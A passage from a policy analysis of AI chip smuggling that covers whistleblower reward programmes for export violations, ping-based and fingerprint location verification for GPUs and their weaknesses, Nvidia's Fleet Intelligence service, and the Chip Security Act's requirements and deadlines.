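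In one of the larger cases, three insiders reported that the brokerage Merrill Lynch was using billions of dollars of its customers' money for its own trading. Merrill paid $415 million to settle the case in 2016. Two years later, the SEC awarded the three insiders a combined $83 million, or 20 percent of the settlement.

Most tips earn nothing. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from just two people, and awarded $255 million to 47 people, according to its annual report. By the end of that year, its whistleblower programme had received roughly 108,000 tips and paid 444 people, about one for every 240 tips. Someone with documents and first-hand knowledge probably has much better odds, because the total includes repeat submissions, weak complaints and recent tips that the SEC was still investigating.

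Awards can also take years. The Merrill whistleblowers waited two years after the settlement, in addition to the time the investigation took. Grunewald argues that insiders are unlikely to risk their careers if they may face a decade of uncertainty, and that long delays have made other programmes less effective. The BIS bill sets a deadline for the first review but none for imposing a fine, collecting it or paying the award.

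There is decent evidence that rewards help expose fraud. Much of it comes from the False Claims Act, an 1863 law that lets private individuals sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of the proceeds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in US healthcare, where these "qui tam" lawsuits are common, and 14 percent in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

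*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) also covers False Claims Act cases. When financial incentives were stronger, people filed more lawsuits, the government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the money had mainly attracted false claims, those shares should have fallen.

Rewards may also deter violations. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) estimates that the SEC programme made accounting fraud 12 to 22 percent less likely at the companies it newly exposed to whistleblowers.

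All three studies concern companies that the US government can easily sue, so the results probably carry over to an American server manufacturer or distributor. They are much weaker evidence about a shell company in Southeast Asia that can close as soon as BIS notices it.

### What insiders can already use

Anyone can report a suspected export violation through BIS's hotline or website, but BIS doesn't pay for tips. Some companies also have internal channels. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, says its members let employees report illegal diversion anonymously, though IAPS points out that the association hasn't named the companies.

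The closest thing to a reward programme for chip tips is the whistleblower programme at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the Treasury that combats money laundering. Congress established the programme in 2020 and extended it to sanctions violations in 2022. BIS encourages people to report export violations to FinCEN because illicit trade often involves money laundering or sanctions evasion.

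According to IAPS, the FinCEN programme covers export violations only if they have a clear connection to money laundering or sanctions, and it pays awards only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action. A civil penalty from BIS alone would therefore not lead to an award. A tip about a ring like the one in Gatekeeper, which received wire transfers from China, might qualify, but one about a distributor that ignored obvious warning signs and sold to a smuggler probably would not.

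Grunewald suggests that Congress could also allow qui tam lawsuits over export violations, which would let an insider go to court without waiting for BIS to act. About 90 percent of the $2.2 billion that the government recovered under the False Claims Act in 2022 came from such lawsuits. However, a federal judge in Florida ruled them unconstitutional in 2024, and the government appealed.

Laws that protect whistleblowers at AI developers mostly concern dangers other than chip smuggling. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Training a model on smuggled chips would not normally count as either. California's general whistleblower law is more useful because it protects employees who report a suspected breach of any state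 or federal law, including export controls. It would presumably also cover a limit on computing power if Congress enacted one, but neither law offers whistleblowers a reward.

### Foreign resellers and a small agency

The most serious objection, as Grunewald acknowledges, is that many chip smugglers are small foreign companies that BIS can't effectively fine. He and IAPS reply that the major server manufacturers and distributors are mostly American, that many foreign companies have assets or business partners in the United States, and that BIS already penalises many violators each year. These points suggest the programme would catch some violations, but they don't solve the problem of fining small foreign resellers.

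A tip about a reseller could still be valuable to BIS, which could blacklist the company, warn its suppliers or stop the next shipment. But the tipster would get nothing for it. A fixed payment would avoid this, though the Senate bill does not include that option. By contrast, the State Department's Rewards for Justice programme, which pays for information about terrorism and other threats, does not tie its rewards to fines.

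IAPS cites the anonymous tip in the Singapore server case as evidence that insiders are willing to come forward, and notes that the SEC has received tips from more than 130 countries. The SEC figure is better evidence for rewards. BIS had no reward programme when the Singapore tipster came forward, so that case can't show how many more people a reward would attract.

Another objection is that BIS already lacks the staff to follow up its leads. Its budget in fiscal year 2025 was $191 million. Even 5 percent of the number of tips the SEC received in 2024 would be about 1,250 a year, or five every working day, and BIS would have to assess each within 60 days. It could ban people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible, which would help if it faced senders like the two people who sent the SEC 14,000 tips.

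IAPS replies that insiders would provide better leads, with documents and context that save investigators time, and notes that BIS's funding rose by 23 percent in fiscal year 2026 and that BIS planned to hire more agents. Both points are reasonable, but the bill provides no new start-up money for BIS to build the system and read the first tips. Unless Congress adds some, the programme could initially take agents from other cases.

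Letting BIS keep some of the fines might also encourage it to pursue unjust penalties to raise money. IAPS recommends restricting the fund to awards and the costs of running the programme. The Senate did not adopt this restriction.

### Accomplices and compliance staff

The people who know most about a smuggling ring are often part of it. The SEC programme cannot pay anyone convicted of a crime related to the case. The Senate bill has no equivalent rule. It does bar awards for information the tipster obtained by breaking criminal law, but it is unclear whether this would exclude a warehouse worker who learned of a scheme by relabelling the boxes.

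That bar also has broad exceptions. A tipster who obtained information illegally can still get an award if, for example, they reasonably believed the company was obstructing an investigation. IAPS suggests that Congress may want to narrow these exceptions.

Paying minor accomplices for tips could be worthwhile because it would give everyone in a smuggling ring a reason to distrust the others. But the bill does not offer immunity from prosecution, so accomplices who fear being charged might still stay quiet.

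Grunewald argues that staging a violation to collect the reward would rarely make sense, because the award is only a fraction of the fine. If conspirators paid a $10 million fine and received $1 million to $3 million back, they would lose at least $7 million. An employee could profit by causing their employer to break the law and then reporting it, but Grunewald knows of no examples from other successful programmes.

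Businesses have also worried that rewards would lead employees to bypass internal compliance departments. The SEC's experience is fairly reassuring, since three-quarters of its whistleblowers in fiscal year 2021 had first tried to report internally, according to IAPS. But the SEC encourages this by giving credit for internal reports and by letting an employee receive an award even if the company then reports itself.

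The Senate bill does neither of these things. An employee who reports a problem internally could lose the award if the company then discloses the violation, because BIS would already know about it from the company. The safest way to secure an award would be to go to BIS first. The House bill, as introduced, makes an exception when the whistleblower was the original source of the information. Adding that exception to the Senate bill would probably fix most of the problem.

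Compliance staff generally can't receive awards for what they learn at work. This rule is meant to stop them from selling information that their employer pays them to handle. It stops applying 120 days after they tell a supervisor or a senior compliance or legal officer what they know. It also doesn't apply if they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation.

Many of the servers in the Super Micro case allegedly went to China within a few weeks, much less than 120 days. Compliance employees could report to BIS immediately, since the rule restricts only awards, but those who wanted to be sure of qualifying for one would have a reason to wait the full 120 days, by which time the servers could be gone.

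## How can a chip show where it is, and how can the answer be faked?

The replica servers in the Super Micro case did not work, so they would have failed a check that required each chip to sign a message. Such a check also doesn't depend on anyone deciding to report a violation. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) rates timed checks of this kind, backed by physical inspections, as the most robust way to verify location, though with significant shortcomings.

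### From a signed reply to a distance

Ping-based location verification needs a landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known place, and a chip that holds its own secret key. A check has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number (the "challenge") and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The server notes when the reply arrives. It then checks the signature with the chip's public key, which matches the secret key without revealing it.
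4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The signature shows that the reply came from something that holds this chip's key. The server does all the timing, so the result does not depend on the chip's clock.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The signal has to go to the chip and come back, so:

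distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

One millisecond (ms) therefore allows at most 100 km.

Suppose a company in Singapore buys a chip, and a landmark server in Singapore receives the chip's reply after 5 ms. The chip is at most 500 km away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 ms, so the chip can't be there. It can't be elsewhere in mainland China either, or on the island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 km from Singapore. But it could still be in Malaysia or Indonesia.

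The chip is probably much closer than 500 km, because signing the message and sending it through network equipment took up some of the 5 ms. The server can't safely subtract that time, because a cheat might have done those things faster.

| Round-trip time to Singapore | Maximum distance | What the reply shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | The chip is in Singapore or just across the border |
| 5 ms | 500 km | The chip is not in China |
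| 26 ms | 2,600 km | The chip could just about be in Shenzhen |
| 60 ms | 6,000 km | The chip could be almost anywhere in East or South-East Asia |

The method works on existing hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips that used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks.

### Fast replies and slow replies

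A cheat can easily delay a reply, but nobody can make a signal travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back faster than physics allows. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply doesn't by itself show where the chip is, because a chip in Shenzhen and a chip in Singapore with a poor connection might both take 60 ms to answer.

A chip that is in its declared location will often respond slowly, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne, gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travels 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul. A verifier therefore needs landmark servers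 close to the data centres and well connected to them.

Brass and Aarne use measured network delays to show how a check might work in Japan. A Japanese company says its chip is in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the chip is really in Tokyo, the signal takes about 4.7 ms each way, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and rules out China. If the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal takes about 24 ms each way, which only puts the chip within 4,848 km of Osaka. That area includes all of Japan and most of China, so the regulator would not know that the chip was in China but would have reason to ask the company for an explanation.

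A chip's past response times can make a slow reply more informative. If a chip has answered in 5 ms every day for a year and then starts taking 50 ms, somebody may have moved it, or the data centre may have changed its internet provider. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), deliberately slowing the replies would probably produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe.

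A cheat can remove some of the delay by renting a private fibre line, which avoids the detours and congestion of the public internet. This could fool a verifier that relies on typical internet delays, but a signal would still take at least 26 ms to travel from Shenzhen to Singapore and back.

The second is that radio and laser links through the air or space are faster than fibre. A cautious verifier could use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, which no signal can exceed. A round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen would then take at least 17 ms, so a 5 ms reply to Singapore would still show that the chip is not in Shenzhen.

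However, this would make it harder to clear honest chips. In the Japanese example, the limit for the chip in Tokyo would rise from 933 km to about 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai. Based on some experiments with real network delays, IAPS thinks a verifier using the higher speed might fail to clear honest chips more than half the time. More landmarks would help. For example, a server in Tokyo itself would probably clear the Tokyo chip easily.

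### Using several landmarks

The response time to each landmark limits the chip to a circle around that landmark, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Suppose a chip in Kuala Lumpur answers servers in Singapore and in Penang, in northern Malaysia, in 4 ms each. The chip is then within 400 km of both. Since the two cities are about 600 km apart, the chip can't be in either one and must be somewhere in the area between them.

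If the verifier uses only these maximum distances, added delay makes the circles larger, which can prevent a chip that is where it should be from being cleared but can't get a smuggled chip cleared. A system that estimates the chip's most likely position is easier to mislead, because a cheat can shift the estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites experiments from 2010 in which researchers moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of avoiding detection.

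For export enforcement, it is often enough to show that a chip is not in China or another restricted country, and the simpler system can do that. However, it may not be precise enough near a border. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian city of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdansk could rule out Kaliningrad only if the reply arrived in less than 1 ms, including the time the chip needs to sign it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests timing signals through satellites where a regulator needs unusual precision. Chip owners would probably have to install antennas, and someone would have to pay for the satellite service.

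An attacker could also take over a landmark server and make it report any response time, including a falsely short one. In research that IAPS cites, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated location by about 700 km. Servers inside the country under suspicion would be the most exposed, because its government could get physical access to them. A verifier could reduce the risk by requiring fast replies to two landmarks with different operators before clearing a chip.

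In 2024, IAPS expected that at most a few dozen landmarks would be enough to check that chips anywhere in the world are outside restricted countries. Transformer reports a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500. Most of the landmarks would have to be near China and Russia, since even a fairly slow response from a chip in Brazil would clearly show that it is outside both countries.

### GPS and network addresses

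GPS is far more precise than a timed reply, usually to within 3 to 100 metres, but it is poorly suited to data centres. The signals often can't get through the walls, and somebody nearby can imitate them to give the receiver a false position. One research team built a device that did this for about $200, according to IAPS. Other researchers steered a yacht off course without its instruments detecting a problem. Military GPS signals are encrypted, but commercial chips can't use them.

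Network-based methods infer a location from an internet address or from nearby Wi-Fi networks and phone masts. Those that use radio signals are typically accurate to between 50 and 500 metres in cities. Network-based methods are easy to fool, since anyone with a virtual private network can appear to be in another country. Both methods could still be a useful extra check on companies that have a lot to lose if a regulator catches them lying.

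Neighbouring machines could also monitor each other, in a system that Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida describes in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. If someone removes one server, the others detect that it is missing. This might catch a thief who steals a few servers, but smugglers often move a whole shipment, which would keep the machines together.

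### The secret key

The timing shows only that something with the chip's key is near the landmark. If someone extracts the key, another device in Singapore could sign the replies while the chip runs in Shenzhen. The replies would arrive quickly and carry valid signatures. This is worse than a slow or missing reply, because the regulator would seem to have good evidence that the chip is where it should be.

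Extracting a key is difficult but may be possible. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's documents place the key on the same piece of silicon as the processor, where it is very small and hard to remove. But the keys belong to Nvidia's Confidential Compute system, which is meant to protect a customer's data while a chip processes it. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design that system to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in a laboratory.

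A smuggler who owns the chip can take as long as they want to extract its key, but they would have to repeat the work for every chip, assuming each has its own key. At the server prices in the Super Micro case, one chip is worth roughly $40,000 to $60,000, so extraction would have to cost much less than that and leave the chip working to be worthwhile. A state that wanted to hide a large cluster would care less about the cost. A software flaw that exposed the keys could be much more damaging than a laboratory attack, because it might work on every chip of the same model.

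Discarded chips are another possible source of keys. Maarten Bron of the electronics company Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering that someone who extracted the identifiers from a discarded chip could in theory transfer them to another chip. A registry would therefore need to record when an owner scraps a chip and stop accepting replies that use its identifiers.

The registry would help against other kinds of spoofing too. If it lists a chip at a particular data centre in Canada, a cheat has to make the chip appear to be there, which is much harder than making it appear to be anywhere outside China. An inspector can also visit the address. If a chip has been responding to location checks from Johor every day and the inspector doesn't find it there, its key has probably leaked.

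IAPS compares an imperfect location check to a spam filter, which stops most junk mail even though a skilled sender can get past it. The analogy fits small smuggling rings, many of which rely on new labels and false paperwork. It fits a state less well, because a state might put most of its chips in one large cluster and could afford to develop a good attack for that cluster.

### Fingerprints instead of keys

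Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its physical quirks, so that there would be no key to steal. No two processors leave the factory exactly alike. In their test, different parts of a chip race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they reach the counter depends partly on tiny differences in the hardware, and the results of many rounds form a fingerprint.

If a chip always produced the same fingerprint, a cheat could record and replay it. So the landmark server sends a random starting number, or seed, that determines which parts of the chip race and how long they wait first. Each seed produces a different fingerprint. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer would run the test with many seeds and store the results. The server would later use each seed only once.

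Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s through a cloud service and ran the test ten times per seed on each chip, using two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They stored eight of every ten runs as the reference and tried to match the other two to the right chip. They identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from a single run, and every time when they took the better match of two runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 percent.

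This is a promising result from a small test. Real use would be easier in one respect, because the server would only have to check the response against one expected chip, not identify which chip sent it. But it would also have to reject every substitute a smuggler might try, from a pool of far more than 24 chips. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether the fingerprints stay the same as chips age, travel and run at different temperatures.

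The method may also work better on some chips than others. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) evaluated a similar test on ordinary graphics chips. The best version identified 93.5 percent of devices in one group but only 32.7 percent in another, compared with 10 percent and 4 percent for guessing. High accuracy on the H200 therefore doesn't guarantee high accuracy on Nvidia's later chips.

Timing is probably the biggest problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, but the response times of a chip in Singapore and one in Shenzhen differ by only about 26 ms, or 0.9 percent of the run. If the running time naturally varies by more than that, or if a cheat can make the chip finish 1 percent faster, the server cannot distinguish the two cities. Tee and Happel acknowledge this type of attack, and say that the method also fails if someone without the chip can simulate it quickly enough to produce its fingerprint.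 They have not yet tested the method against people trying to defeat it.

If the manufacturer recorded eight runs for each seed, as in the test, preparing enough fingerprints for one check a day for five years would also occupy each chip for almost 12 hours before it was sold. Preparing for weekly checks would take less than two hours. Fingerprints might therefore be more useful for occasionally testing whether a key has leaked than for replacing the key.

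### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters story in The Standard, reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, based on how long the chip took to communicate with servers run by Nvidia. An Nvidia official said the result would be about as good as what other internet services can provide. That month, Nvidia described the software as an optional service for monitoring a company's chips, and said that Nvidia chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

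Nvidia released the service in 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a program on each server, which sends Nvidia data such as power use, temperature and errors. The program can't change the chips' settings. Every day, or whenever the customer asks, the chips also produce signed measurements of their firmware, and Nvidia checks that these match the official version. This confirms that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware.

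The signed check works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The service can monitor older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but cannot verify them this way. This seems to be a limit of the service more than of the hardware, since the successful demonstration of ping-based verification used H100s. All the chip models named in Operation Gatekeeper were Hopper chips or older.

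It is unclear how hard it would be to fake a location in Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia's technical introduction explains how the service verifies a chip's identity, but does not mention a timed location check. It says that customers can view their chips by the site where they enrolled them. These locations are only as reliable as the customer who enrolled the chips. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. In the same article, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said that Nvidia staff had privately told him they could implement the bill's location checks.

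On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. The service had been largely voluntary until then, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Nvidia said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that the company would keep visiting customers' sites.

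The new requirement gives Nvidia some leverage, because it can refuse to sell more chips to a neocloud whose existing chips disappear from the system. The requirement will be less effective against a front company that claims to be a university or a manufacturer, or a reseller that never intends to switch the chips on. A smuggler's customer in China has no reason to install the program.

### Who is using the chip?

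Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is, not who owns it, who is renting it or what they are doing with it. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, described this to AI Frontiers as a privacy advantage, since the regulator would learn nothing about the customer's work.

A location check cannot enforce the November rule on remote access. The landmark server receives the same 5 ms reply from a chip in Singapore whether the customer is a company in Beijing or a local bank. Fleet Intelligence could show that the chip is busy, but not who is using it. To identify the customer, an investigator would need contracts, payment records or logs of who connected to the data centre. Other devices might be able to attest to what a chip computes, but they would not necessarily identify the customer either.

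### Chips that don't answer

A chip can't reply if it is switched off or has no connection to the landmark servers. It may be in a crate, waiting for repair, or running in a secure facility that its owner has cut off from the internet, but it may also have been smuggled to China. Training a model doesn't require an internet connection once the data and software are in place, so a smuggler's customer could keep the chips offline and lose fairly little.

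A lack of response is more suspicious when it involves many chips at once. If a Malaysian company buys 1,000 chips and 20 have not responded after three months, some are probably spares or faulty. If none has responded, BIS has a good reason to send an inspector. But by then the chips may already have been moved elsewhere, as many allegedly were in the Super Micro case, and a company can easily say that its data centre isn't finished yet.

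One response to chips that don't report their location is geofencing, in which a chip would slow down or stop working unless it had recently confirmed that it was in an approved place. That would affect offline chips in China too, but Burga told Semiconductor Engineering that it is "a very different thing" from verification because it creates a way to shut down chips remotely. Whoever controlled that function could misuse it, and an attacker might gain access to it. A fault in the system could also disable honest customers' chips.

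In an ordinary check, the landmark server decides whether the chip is close enough. If a geofenced chip makes that decision itself, it needs a reliable clock and a way to recognise a genuine landmark. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus warned Semiconductor Engineering that the operator of a private data centre could otherwise imitate the outside servers, and the chip would accept the fake answers. The landmarks would therefore have to sign their messages as well.

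### Chips already sold

Nvidia has already built the necessary keys into existing chips, and IAPS and Petrie both think a firmware update would be enough to let those chips take part in location checks. Honest owners might install the update, particularly if they wanted Nvidia's support or permission to buy more chips, but people who hold smuggled chips almost certainly would not.

An update could still narrow the search. Suppose Nvidia sold 10,000 chips through distributors in one country, and the owners of 8,000 of them install the update and pass the check. Investigators could then concentrate on the companies that bought the other 2,000. Some of those chips will have honest second-hand owners who have never heard of the scheme, so investigators would have to trace the chips from one company to the next through sales records, which a smuggler may have falsified.

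## Should location checks be required by law?

Nvidia can stop supplying a cloud company that won't run its monitoring software, but no American law yet requires location checks on exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text on March 26, 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), by a vote of 42 to 0 (*UNANIMOUS*, a press release from Huizenga's office).

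### What the bill requires

Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

The mechanism doesn't have to be part of the chip, despite its name. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes a definition that includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved address. Another option is ping-based location verification, and a third is for the company to certify where its chips are, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Rehman counts about four options. Any one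 of them would satisfy the law, and Commerce would choose which to require.

The same law could therefore produce a strict scheme or a very weak one. If a company in Malaysia bought 1,000 chips, a landmark server could test every chip daily under a ping-based scheme, while certification might require only that an executive sign a form once a year. Anyone willing to forge a lease, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case, would presumably also sign a false form.

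The Senate bill as introduced covers products with the export classifications 3A090 (advanced chips) and 4A090 (computers that contain them), according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. These products include Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell chips, and in 2025 they also included its RTX 4090, a gaming card.

Companies would have to tell BIS whenever the mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of restricted destinations, but they would first get a reasonable time to repeat the check or repair the mechanism. They would also have to report evidence of tampering, including attempted spoofing.

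This duty is broader than the one in the 2025 Senate bill, which CSIS describes as a duty to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. If a smuggler's customer kept the chips offline, the committee's version would require a report because of the failure to confirm their location. The fact that a chip stops responding is not, on its own, credible evidence of smuggling.

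Many honest owners would trigger reports too. If the scheme covered a million chips abroad and 1 percent of them failed to respond, BIS would receive reports about 10,000 chips. It had only about a dozen export control officers overseas in 2025, so it would have to prioritize, for instance by starting with buyers whose whole shipment had stopped responding.

The bill also has a gap because it covers only chips that companies send abroad or transfer there. The ring in Operation Gatekeeper allegedly bought chips inside the United States, partly by claiming that the customers were American. A chip sold that way has no approved foreign address for an inspector to visit, and smugglers would not add a security mechanism before shipping it out. A ping function in every chip, including those for American customers, might catch some of these cases, but the requirement that Rehman quotes does not extend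 to every chip.

### The deadlines

The committee gave Commerce more time than the original bill did. The last column shows the latest possible dates if the committee's text became law in December 2026.

| Step | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Issue the rule on reporting | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
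| Finish a study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the study | December 2030 |

Rehman, who has no legal background, suspects that the chip industry lobbied for the longer deadlines. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster. If it took the full year and smuggling continued at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025, about 280,000 more chips would reach China before the first requirement took effect.

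Some delay is reasonable, since Commerce has to write a rule and companies have to adapt. But a year seems long for the basic requirement, because the bill only requires techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law.

### The defence bill

The Chip Security Act was not yet law when Faisal reported the deal to attach it to the annual defence bill, because Congress had not passed that bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the package of chip bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

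The package has opponents in both the United States and China. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to leave out the chip measures to avoid harming the American chip industry. Beijing had already denounced the plan in July, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

Even with an agreement to attach the Act, negotiators could still change the deadlines or the list of permitted methods in the committee's version. Either change could matter more than whether the Act passes under its current name.

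### Which methods are good enough?

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares the options in the most detail. It covers five categories of method, which Feldgoise lists in his interview with Tavenner. The ways of cheating in the last column are illustrative examples.

| Category | How it works | How a smuggler might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Stage replicas, or move the chips after the visit |
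| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an examiner | Keep a few chips back to send in |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | Film in another building |
| Inventory management tool | Software keeps a list of chips and sites | Enter a false site |
| Geolocation | Satellite signals, network connections or timed replies indicate where the chip is | Imitate the satellite, disguise the network address or steal the chip's key |

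CSET judges each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, this means the enforcer can check the answer independently, the answer is precise enough to be useful, cheating is difficult, and the check can happen again after the chip is sold.

Only physical inspections and ping-based checks meet all four criteria, according to CSET. The other methods are not secure enough, and some are also not verifiable or accurate enough. Feldgoise and his colleagues recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria. The committee's text would let Commerce accept a company's own certification, which would probably not meet the criteria because BIS would have to trust the company it is supposed to be checking.

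*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an IAPS report co-authored by Avellar, is somewhat more permissive. It looks for methods that the government could introduce within about a year and includes video inspections in a layered system. The two positions are compatible. A video call may be too easy to fake to clear a buyer on its own, but it's a cheap way to find a buyer who can't show any chips.

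### What the checks would cost

CSET also modeled the cost-effectiveness of the two methods that met its criteria. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect in each one. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario.

That is a strong result, though less strong than 10 million separate experiments would be. A model like this combines different assumptions about uncertain inputs, such as the price of an inspection or the share of chips that smugglers divert. Seven inputs with ten possible values each would produce 10 million combinations. Running so many scenarios shows that the ranking holds across the whole range of assumptions, but the real values could still fall outside that range.

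Cost per chip found is also only one way to compare the methods. Suppose, using invented numbers rather than CSET's, that 200 foreign buyers have 500 chips each, and ten of them have sent all of theirs to China. A visit costs $20,000 and always reveals whether the chips are there. A ping-based system costs $1 million and flags four of the ten smugglers, because the other six have stolen keys or good excuses. It also flags some honest buyers, and BIS visits everyone it flags.

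| Approach | Total cost | Diverted chips found | Found per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit 50 buyers at random | $1 million | 1,250 on average | 1,250 |
| Visit all 200 buyers | $4 million | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| Ping-based checks, with 16 false alarms | $1.4 million | 2,000 | about 1,430 |
| Ping-based checks, with 36 false alarms | $1.8 million | 2,000 | about 1,110 |

With 16 false alarms, ping-based checks find the most chips per dollar, but visiting every buyer finds more than twice as many chips. With 36 false alarms, the visits find more chips both in total and per dollar. CSET found no scenario in which inspections found more chips per dollar, so its inputs must be more favourable to ping-based checks than those in the last row.

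Ping-based checks would probably be cheap. In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It later raised its estimate of the number of landmark servers, which would presumably increase the cost. But even $10 million would be small compared with the value of the chips, since it would buy only 250 of them at $40,000 each.

Feldgoise recommends physical inspections as a supplement to ping-based checks, especially for following up on leads. He expects location verification to give BIS leads by flagging chips that are not where they should be, and to force smugglers to spend money on getting around it. The added cost could deter some smuggling, but he calls the amount "unknowable".

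A legal requirement could deter small smuggling rings much more than large ones. If evading the checks costs a ring $5 million, that adds $5,000 per chip if it moves 1,000 chips, but only $50 per chip if it moves 100,000. The requirement could therefore drive out small smugglers and leave the market to larger ones. That might still help BIS, because a large ring involves more people and paperwork and is probably easier to find.

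### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who worked with Nvidia on the technical questions, recalled the company's representatives saying privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

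Foster has an interest in making his bill look practical, so his recollection alone would be modest evidence. But Nvidia's location software, its November requirement for neoclouds, and the successful demonstration of timed checks on H100s all support it.

It is fairer to call ping-based location checks untested than infeasible, because nobody has run them on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners were trying to cheat. A system can work well for cooperative customers and still fail when someone finds a way to extract the keys. The bill partly allows for this, because it requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable". If ping-based checks proved unreliable, Commerce could require inspections.

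The bill would require less than real-time tracking, which an opponent writing in Tech Policy Press argues is not feasible at scale and would need vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. A weekly check would usually be enough for BIS to learn that a chip has left Malaysia.

The same article points out that knowing where a chip is doesn't show who controls or uses it. That is a better objection, but it matters mainly for the November rule on remote access. A location check could still catch physical smuggling, which the bill is meant to stop.

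Nvidia's position on smuggling has changed. In 2025, it argued that building large data centres with smuggled chips made no technical or economic sense (Marketplace, 2025). At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang said he believed that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

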